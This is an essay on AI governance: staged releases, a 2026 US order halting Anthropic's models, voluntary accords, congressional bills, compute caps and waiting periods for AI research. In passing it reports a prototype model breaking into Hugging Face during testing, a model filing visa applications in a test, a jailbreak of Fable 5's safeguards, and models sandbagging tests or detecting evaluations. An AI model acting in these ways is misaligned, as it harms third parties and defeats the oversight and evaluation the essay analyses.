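OpenAI made staged release widely known in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first released only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how readers reacted to the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse before the full release.

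OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 delayed public access to the full model by nine months at most, and probably less, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of about the same size in August 2019. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn a version once people had downloaded it. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is better evidence of how to run a staged release than of whether one prevents harm.

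Anthropic used the method in April 2026 for a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. These organisations could then repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, went on general release. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on those safeguards. To leave a margin for error, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

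Most of the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 therefore went to repairing software and building filters. The US government also had time to write an executive order, which was signed on 2 June. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials on the order. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the order relied on voluntary checks before release.

A company that runs its own staged rollout decides what evidence each stage requires and when it starts, and can change either. It also decides who gets access first. A software firm in the Glasswing programme could use Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own software, while a hospital outside the programme had to wait.

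### Driverless cars in California

California has run a staged approval system for driverless cars since 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. Companies must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee and report any collision within ten days. To test without a driver, they also need a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge fares.

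Waymo, Google's sister company, received a permit to test with safety drivers in September 2014 and one to test without them in October 2018. In August 2023, almost nine years after the first permit, it won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Its rival Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, had been allowed to charge for driverless rides since June 2022, but only with up to 30 cars, on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog.

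The commission lifted these limits for Cruise in the same August 2023 decision, by three votes to one. The city's fire department had objected, after recording more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. A week later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and at the DMV's request Cruise halved its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

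On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the commission's vote. The agency called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by at first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a month later. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

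### What carries over to general-purpose models

California's system is useful mainly because each permit limits the harm from a mistake. Regulators let Cruise start with 30 cars at night before they allowed more. An AI regulator could limit a new model's users, its access to the internet or the decisions it may make about people, and relax the limits as evidence came in. It could also act against one developer without stopping the rest, as the DMV did.

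Risk is much harder to measure for AI models than for driverless cars. Regulators can count a car's miles and collisions and compare them with those of human drivers, although they lacked good data even for this in August 2023. A general-purpose model writes code, gives medical advice and screens job applicants, and no single unit measures risk across all of these uses. Its harms can also be harder to detect than collisions, which usually have witnesses, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a model marked her down.

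A car under test mainly endangers people nearby, but a model with strong hacking skills can do damage anywhere, even during testing, as happened when OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face. Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the break-in. The timetable for cars would also be too slow for AI. If frontier models appear every four months, a nine-year approval process would leave each one 27 models behind by its public release. An AI regulator would have to approve most models within weeks, which would leave it with less evidence.

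### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government stopped a frontier model after release for the first time, and it did so without a permit system. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

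Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The government had not published the letter or its legal basis when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They thought the letter most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad.

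The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account is much more detailed, but the company had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders could not check the government's reasoning.

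Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

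The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving government evaluators earlier access to important new models and lending them computing power for tests.

The halt led one company to make promises about security, but it produced no rule for competitors and no new right for the users who lost access. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, saw the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's record on AI. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled the company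 out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. A published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

### The White House Accord

The administration then turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process and make sure problems get fixed.

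The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 3 December, the White House published the first deadlines, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

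The Accord covers models in training, but it does not require a company to hold a model back until an auditor approves it, so it may not delay any releases. An audit that criticizes the company would go to a committee of its board, and the public might never see it.

The task force can put pressure on companies in other ways. In October it told them to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that an Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action by submitting visa applications during a test.

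### Three bills in Congress

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation of models before both internal deployment and release. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. According to Stan (2026), senators were then drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

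By early December members of Congress had produced three bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | Approval and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
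| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

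The SAFE draft requires tests before internal deployment as well as before release, so it would cover a model that the company never meant to sell. It also has rules on liability and capability growth. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR requires approval before release, which need not slow internal use. They see MONITOR's licence as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

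The original FRONTIER Act came out in July, seven weeks after the Great American AI Act draft on which it drew, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Act gave the new regulator 180 days to write rules for licensing independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers. The same limit applied to setting the minimum contents of companies' safety plans, as set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The regulator could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which the regulator would need if engineers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

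Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most other duties would start only after 18 months. Hashim calls this the bill's biggest problem. If a new frontier model came out every four months, four would be released before the routine tests began. Officials could use the emergency power in the meantime, but they would have no standards to apply, much as in June.

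SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Like the Sanders bill, all three will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester usually sees a model for a few weeks before release and must trust the developer's description of everything else. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei called for in September, work inside the company and can follow a model through training and internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes writing them into federal law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that legislation should require independent monitors at every AI company, including those that have not volunteered.

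In Cruise's case, the DMV depended on the company to show it what had happened. Evaluators with their own access to records could have checked for themselves. They could also warn the regulator months before a release, giving it more time to write conditions for the release.

They may, however, come to see things as their hosts do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, limits how long they can stay at one site for this reason. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss is also in a weak position to report bad news. The SAFE draft deals with that problem by having the evaluators work for the government, but officials would have to find enough skilled people and let them see trade secrets.

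### Where gates fail

Approval before release is only as reliable as the tests it depends on. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, line by line and found that it relied on tests that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its duties depend. A model may also behave well in a test but not after release. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from real use.

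The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block one. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a company would lose nothing if CAISI were overworked. In Khan's view, the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

Private verifiers could provide more staff to vet models, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counts them, along with CAISI, among the strongest options for doing so. But somebody has to train and license them first, and if developers choose and pay them, they have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testing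 could be faster and more independent.

Regulators can also give way to the companies they oversee. Anthropic's proposal for federal testing is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face a developer with hundreds of millions of users and a White House worried about losing to China. It might also come under pressure to punish a company the president dislikes.

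The main weakness for rules on rights is that the blueprint limits safety to catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Khan notes that it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. A model could pass every test and still rank job applicants unfairly. Legislators could require a discrimination test before approval, but a laboratory test would catch only part of the problem, because much depends on how each employer sets up the model and whether applicants can appeal.

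### Industry's objections, and the replies

Developers object most strongly to a standard that nobody can meet. Anthropic said that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new frontier releases. A regulator could instead assess how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks by this measure, and by how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort they take to use and how easily people can find them. The companies would be helping to write their own test, so the regulator would need enough expertise to set the pass mark itself.

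Holding back a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. When Fable 5 went offline, software engineers lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use other models. Staged access partly addresses this problem by giving defenders access first, as Glasswing did. But it also gives whoever decides the list of early users a good deal of power over everyone left off it. Both Anthropic and the government have made such lists.

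Smaller companies worry about the cost of audits, which OpenAI or Google can afford more easily than a start-up can. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest firms, but firms that grow past the threshold face a sudden expense. Khan says that until legislators set the threshold and decide who pays, nobody can tell whether the blueprint would protect newcomers or incumbents.

Another objection is that requiring approval in one country achieves little while rival models elsewhere have the same abilities. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir cites the June order as an example, because other models could already find the flaws that worried officials. That is a good argument against the June order, which targeted one company over an ability that other models shared. It is weaker against delaying a model that can do something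 its rivals cannot, although that delay helps only until they catch up.

Sacks and Trump think companies can be trusted to check themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies reply that developers have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets each company decide what to disclose. The December deadlines will partly test whether companies can be trusted, because outsiders can see whether all six have named an auditor by New Year, though it will be much harder to see what each auditor was allowed to examine.

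## Compute caps and waiting periods for AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, a rule that requires approval only for release gives legislators little extra time, because a company can use the model awaiting approval to build its next one. Waiting periods and limits on computing power for research slow this internal work directly.

How much compute caps and waiting periods matter depends on how much AI already contributes to AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked through these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all then forecast that AI would be able to replace a company's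 human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI progress.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit for that acceleration. When researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. Counting the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. A cap on research computing power should slow progress a good deal if chips drive much of it, but keeping the newest models out of research should work better if AI labour drives it.

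### What each rule limits

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capability research. Such research includes training more capable models, testing new methods, producing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15%. In their example of a company without a cap, capability research uses 64% of computing power and serving customers uses 19%.

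Requiring a minimum share of compute for other uses has much the same effect as capping research compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland, Larsen and Dean, suggests this in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper would reserve at least 70% for serving customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Raising the customers' share to 100% would effectively pause training.

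A company could get around the customers' share by having an outside firm use the company's models to produce training data, then buying that data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The second ban would also protect customers' privacy, though the group proposes it to close this loophole.

The safety research would have to be public because most projects mix safety and capability research, and regulators would struggle to separate them. A company that used these chips for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, work out which details companies may withhold, and only then raise the minimum.

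A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capability research until a set time has passed. Amodei suggests one to stop AI models from building their successors without human involvement. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

Drafters also have to decide when the wait starts, since a company saves many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the company file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor. The company would then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using that version for anything except safety testing. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.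 The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

Under a capability threshold, a company may not train or use a model with certain abilities until its safeguards are strong enough, so the length of the delay depends on how long the safety work takes.

### A waiting period in a toy model

A simple model shows why a waiting period usually delays the next model by less than its own length. Suppose that every generation of models takes the same amount of work to build, and that each new model makes research g times as fast as the one before. Without a waiting period, the company uses a new model for research from the first day. With a wait of w months, it spends those months working at the old speed, and gets done only what the new model would have done in w/g months. The next generation therefore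 arrives late by

w − w/g = w(1 − 1/g).

With a wait of two months and g = 1.5, the company loses two-thirds of a month per generation. If it took six months to build its latest model, the next three would take 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months without the wait and 4.7, 3.3 and 2.4 months with it, a total delay of two months.

If AI does not speed up research, g equals 1 and the wait causes no delay. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to cause little delay.

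The formula holds only while developing a generation at the old speed would take longer than the wait. In the example, the company would finish the fourth later model in less than two months, before it was allowed to use the third for research. From then on, its researchers would have to use models at least two generations old.

A fixed wait also prevents what mathematicians call a finite-time explosion. Without a wait, each generation in the example takes two-thirds as long as the last, so the total never exceeds 12 months however many generations there are. This could not literally happen, but it describes progress too fast for anyone to respond to. With a two-month wait, the company can never use a model less than two months old, which limits how fast its research can go over the next two months.

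*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, any fixed delay in putting improvements to use, however short, prevents a finite-time explosion. Moving a constant share of research effort to other work, as a compute cap would, only postpones the explosion.

Progress with a delay could still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and Li and colleagues' illustrative values, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become ten times as good would be a hundred times as good about six months later, and ten thousand times as good about six months after that. They stress that their numbers are not forecasts, and the proof depends on improvements having no other way to speed up research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* also concludes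 that the delay becomes the limiting factor as research gets faster, though coordination problems may slow research first.

### Published estimates

The main published estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress or from people working closely with it. They use different milestones:

- Full automation of AI research comes when AI matches the best human AI researchers.
- Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes when AI outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task.
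- Superintelligence is later still.

Lifland estimates the effect of Amodei's proposed wait assuming it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, an assumption he calls generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
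|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
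| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Estimates of the delay from waiting periods differ mostly because they use different milestones. Each model generation adds some delay, so later milestones are delayed more. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delay rises from two weeks to four and then to just over five. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays stay small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

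Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins improving itself. In the toy model with g = 1.5, a 14-day wait would add 28 days to the time those six generations take, the same as Lifland's four weeks for white-collar work. The match is partly luck, since nobody has measured g and the generations might become too short for the formula to apply.

Because the estimates share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions. In *AI Takeoff*, another LessWrong writer, ronbodkin (2026), used a variant of the model and changed only how quickly AI gets better at judging whether an experimental result has real value. With no slowdown, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if this skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and by February 2029 if it improves at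 a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference is several times the effect of any of the waiting periods.

Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei calls this a small first step. Häggström, who compared the slowdown to a car slowing in fog, now thinks the car would slow only from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, not to 50 as he first thought. Lifland is more positive, because he thinks a company that practises a short wait learns how to carry out a longer one.

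Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Its other research continued, which is why the estimated effect is only two to three days. Researchers can use those weeks to improve their methods, so the later run should produce a better model than the original run would have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

These waits are short compared with the time rule-making takes. A 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about half the length of the public comment period alone in New York's early data-centre bill. A year's delay from a 15% cap would be more useful to legislators, although Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate. They do not expect a year to be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

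### How far a cap slows research

A cap slows research by less than the cut in computing power, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. Gan (2026) presents an economic model of a single laboratory in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of chips devoted to it. Halving the chips then cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Tadepalli uses an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5, which gives about 73% if research labour stays the same.

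By the square-root rule, cutting research's share of computing power from 64% to 15% would slow research to a little under half its former pace. The slowdown would grow over time, because weaker models would do the next round of research. But a company could undo some of it by buying more chips, because the cap limits only the share used for research. If a company under a 15% cap doubled its chips, its researchers would have twice as many to use.

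A compute cap takes effect at once because it removes chips that researchers are using now, whereas a waiting period does little until AI is doing much of the research. The AI Futures Project sees this early effect as a weakness of caps, because a constant cap gains most of its time while models are relatively weak. Time gained later would be worth more, since the danger would be greater and the models would be better at helping with safety research.

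In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, published on LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) favour using both compute caps and deployment lags if politics allows, but slightly prefer the cap if only one can be chosen. Another option is to tighten the cap as models improve. Using illustrative values, Li and colleagues find that explosive growth becomes steady exponential growth if a company moves 47% of its automated research effort to other work by the time software is ten times as good as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as good. They add that slower growth in capabilities does not guarantee that safety research keeps up.

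A regulator can't enforce compute caps or waiting periods without knowing what a company's chips are doing. A company could observe a waiting period on the chips its auditors monitor and break it on others. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on research need verified reports of computing use, including limits that aren't defined in terms of computing power.

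Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In a longer version under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were honest.

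Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but they think further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

### More computing power for customers

A compute cap on research leaves a company with spare chips and a strong incentive to sell their use. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64% to about 20% of computing power raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, which is 2.7 times as much. To find buyers, the company would probably lower prices, raise usage limits or look for new markets, which might speed up adoption of existing models.

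Legislators would then have more time before the next model arrives but less time before people depend on the current one. That trade-off is good for a law on who controls the most capable models, but it could be bad for a law on hiring software or police surveillance. Reserving a minimum share of chips for customers makes the problem worse than a simple cap does, because the company can't leave those chips idle. To slow both research and adoption, a government would have to combine the limit with other measures, such as taxes or duties on employers.

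Slowing research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. Gan compares taking chips for more safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. If the company can easily switch its research chips to serving customers once research is finished, slowing research also makes customers wait longer for those chips. If it can't, customers lose less from the delay, and taking chips from research becomes the less harmful choice.

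In Gan's main scenario, which borrows its risk figures from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research early cuts it to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These probabilities are assumptions that Gan uses to compare policies, not measurements. The result depends on how much a company spends on research. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at that level, it is cheaper to take the chips from capability research than from customers.

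Taking chips only from customer use would not give legislators more time to write rules, even if it improved safety, because new capabilities would arrive on the same dates as before. The case for slowing research is therefore stronger for people who want time for laws than for people who only want more safety research.

One version of the waiting period is meant to speed up release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would then find faults that the company's own tests had missed. The LessWrong user AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the main argument as being that letting the public use a model is less dangerous than using it to build its successor,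 so a company that considers a model too risky to release should not use it for research either.

Patel's rule would also stop a company from gaining a long private lead by keeping its best model for its own research. If it were combined with an approval rule like those in the bills before Congress, a regulator who blocked a model's release would also block its use in capability research, and so slow development. But Patel's rule would also push companies to release models they might otherwise have kept back, leaving less time to write rules on how people may use them.

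### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains both a cap and a waiting period. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in California in early December 2026. The most detailed account is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, dated 9 December 2026. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, and they criticize it because they want it to be stricter.

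Both limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. The bill would cap the share of computing power these companies use for frontier research. It would also bar them from using a frontier model to automate frontier research for a set period after they last changed its parameters, though they could still train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. Becker has yet to fill in the two most important numbers, the percentage of the cap and the length of the wait.

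From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress also has rules on capability growth. Limiting growth requires an agreed measure of capability, and the AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for comparing models. The project warns that companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear.

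The largest gap in SB 27 is its exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. As training methods improve, a new small model can outperform a larger one that is several months old. Suppose a company trains a large model in May and must wait six months before using it for research. It could instead train a small model in June with the latest methods and use it the same day. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for this, in which case the wait would do little to slow research. If companies could also avoid the cap by working only with small models, the bill would achieve even less.

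The exemption could also let companies escape the definition of a covered developer. Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could shift research to smaller models until its counted spending fell below that sum. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it outright would extend the rules to many harmless small models, though only at companies large enough to meet the spending test.

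They find several other gaps:

- A start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without waiting, and the computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. The results might then find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and so pick the method that made its research share look smallest.
- Nobody independent would have to check the companies' reports of computing use until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The regulator would have no power to audit them in the meantime.
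- Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, and the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

The starting date could matter as much as the gaps. Ordinary California laws take effect in the January after they pass, so an April start would need the two-thirds vote required for urgent laws. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by May 2027, and his colleagues' median dates are later that year. If they are right, even a prompt start might come too late to slow much of the research that still involves people. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could gain a year or so, but call that estimate "quite optimistic".

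### Thresholds or caps

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power used for AI research. Amodei would rather have the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. They agree on waiting periods in principle but disagree about how long they should be.

Many of the best arguments for thresholds come from the AI Futures Project itself. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally. Under a limit on risk, a company can move faster by making its models safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read or paying for closer monitoring. A company that catches a model trying to sabotage its successor should stop using that model, but a cap would not require this. In August the group called limits on risk its best guess at the ideal system. Several outside assessors would estimate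 the danger each company poses, and regulators might limit each company to something like a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month.

By December, the group had concluded that this was not yet the right way to slow AI. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating such risks, and companies would press assessors to find their models safe. An auditor checking a cap still has to classify research projects, but can compare the results with logs of how many hours each chip ran. Relying on assessors' judgement also makes it easier for a hostile government to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a cap applies to every frontier company equally. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

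The choice between a cap and a safety threshold also affects how much time legislators have to pass laws on power and rights. A company that meets a safety threshold may proceed at once, even if legislators have not decided who should control the model or what an employer may do with it. A cap slows research for as long as it is in force, whether or not the models are safe. Legislators could also add their own conditions to a threshold. For example, they could bar a company from training a more capable model until it had adequate safeguards and a law on automated decisions was in place. None of the proposals for AI research described here includes such a condition.

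## Taxes, liability and labour agreements that slow adoption

Frictions are costs, duties or procedures that make it harder to replace people with AI without banning AI. They slow adoption directly, whereas a cap on AI research may speed it up. An insurance company that could save $10,000 a year by automating a claims desk will do it at once if switching costs nothing. If it must first pay a tax, buy extra liability cover and give staff six months' notice, it may wait until the software is cheaper or better. Employers who would save the most still automate first, and the others follow over several years.

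During the years of slower adoption, legislators can write rules on hiring software, dismissal or surveillance at work while most employers still have staff who know how to do the job without AI.

### Workers who move slowly

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask whether a government should tax a technology even if it will eventually make everyone better off. Workers in their model start out identical, but some hold jobs that a new technology can do. As the technology gets cheaper, it pulls down wages in those jobs, and workers leave for other jobs at a slow, steady rate. The government cannot simply compensate them, because it cannot easily tell whether someone lost income to the technology or for another reason.

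A small tax on the technology then does more good than harm. The automation it prevents would barely have saved employers any money, so output hardly falls. But wages stay higher in the affected jobs, where people most need the income, and the government has revenue to share out. At any date, the best tax rate is

τ = Σ (W/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × ε,

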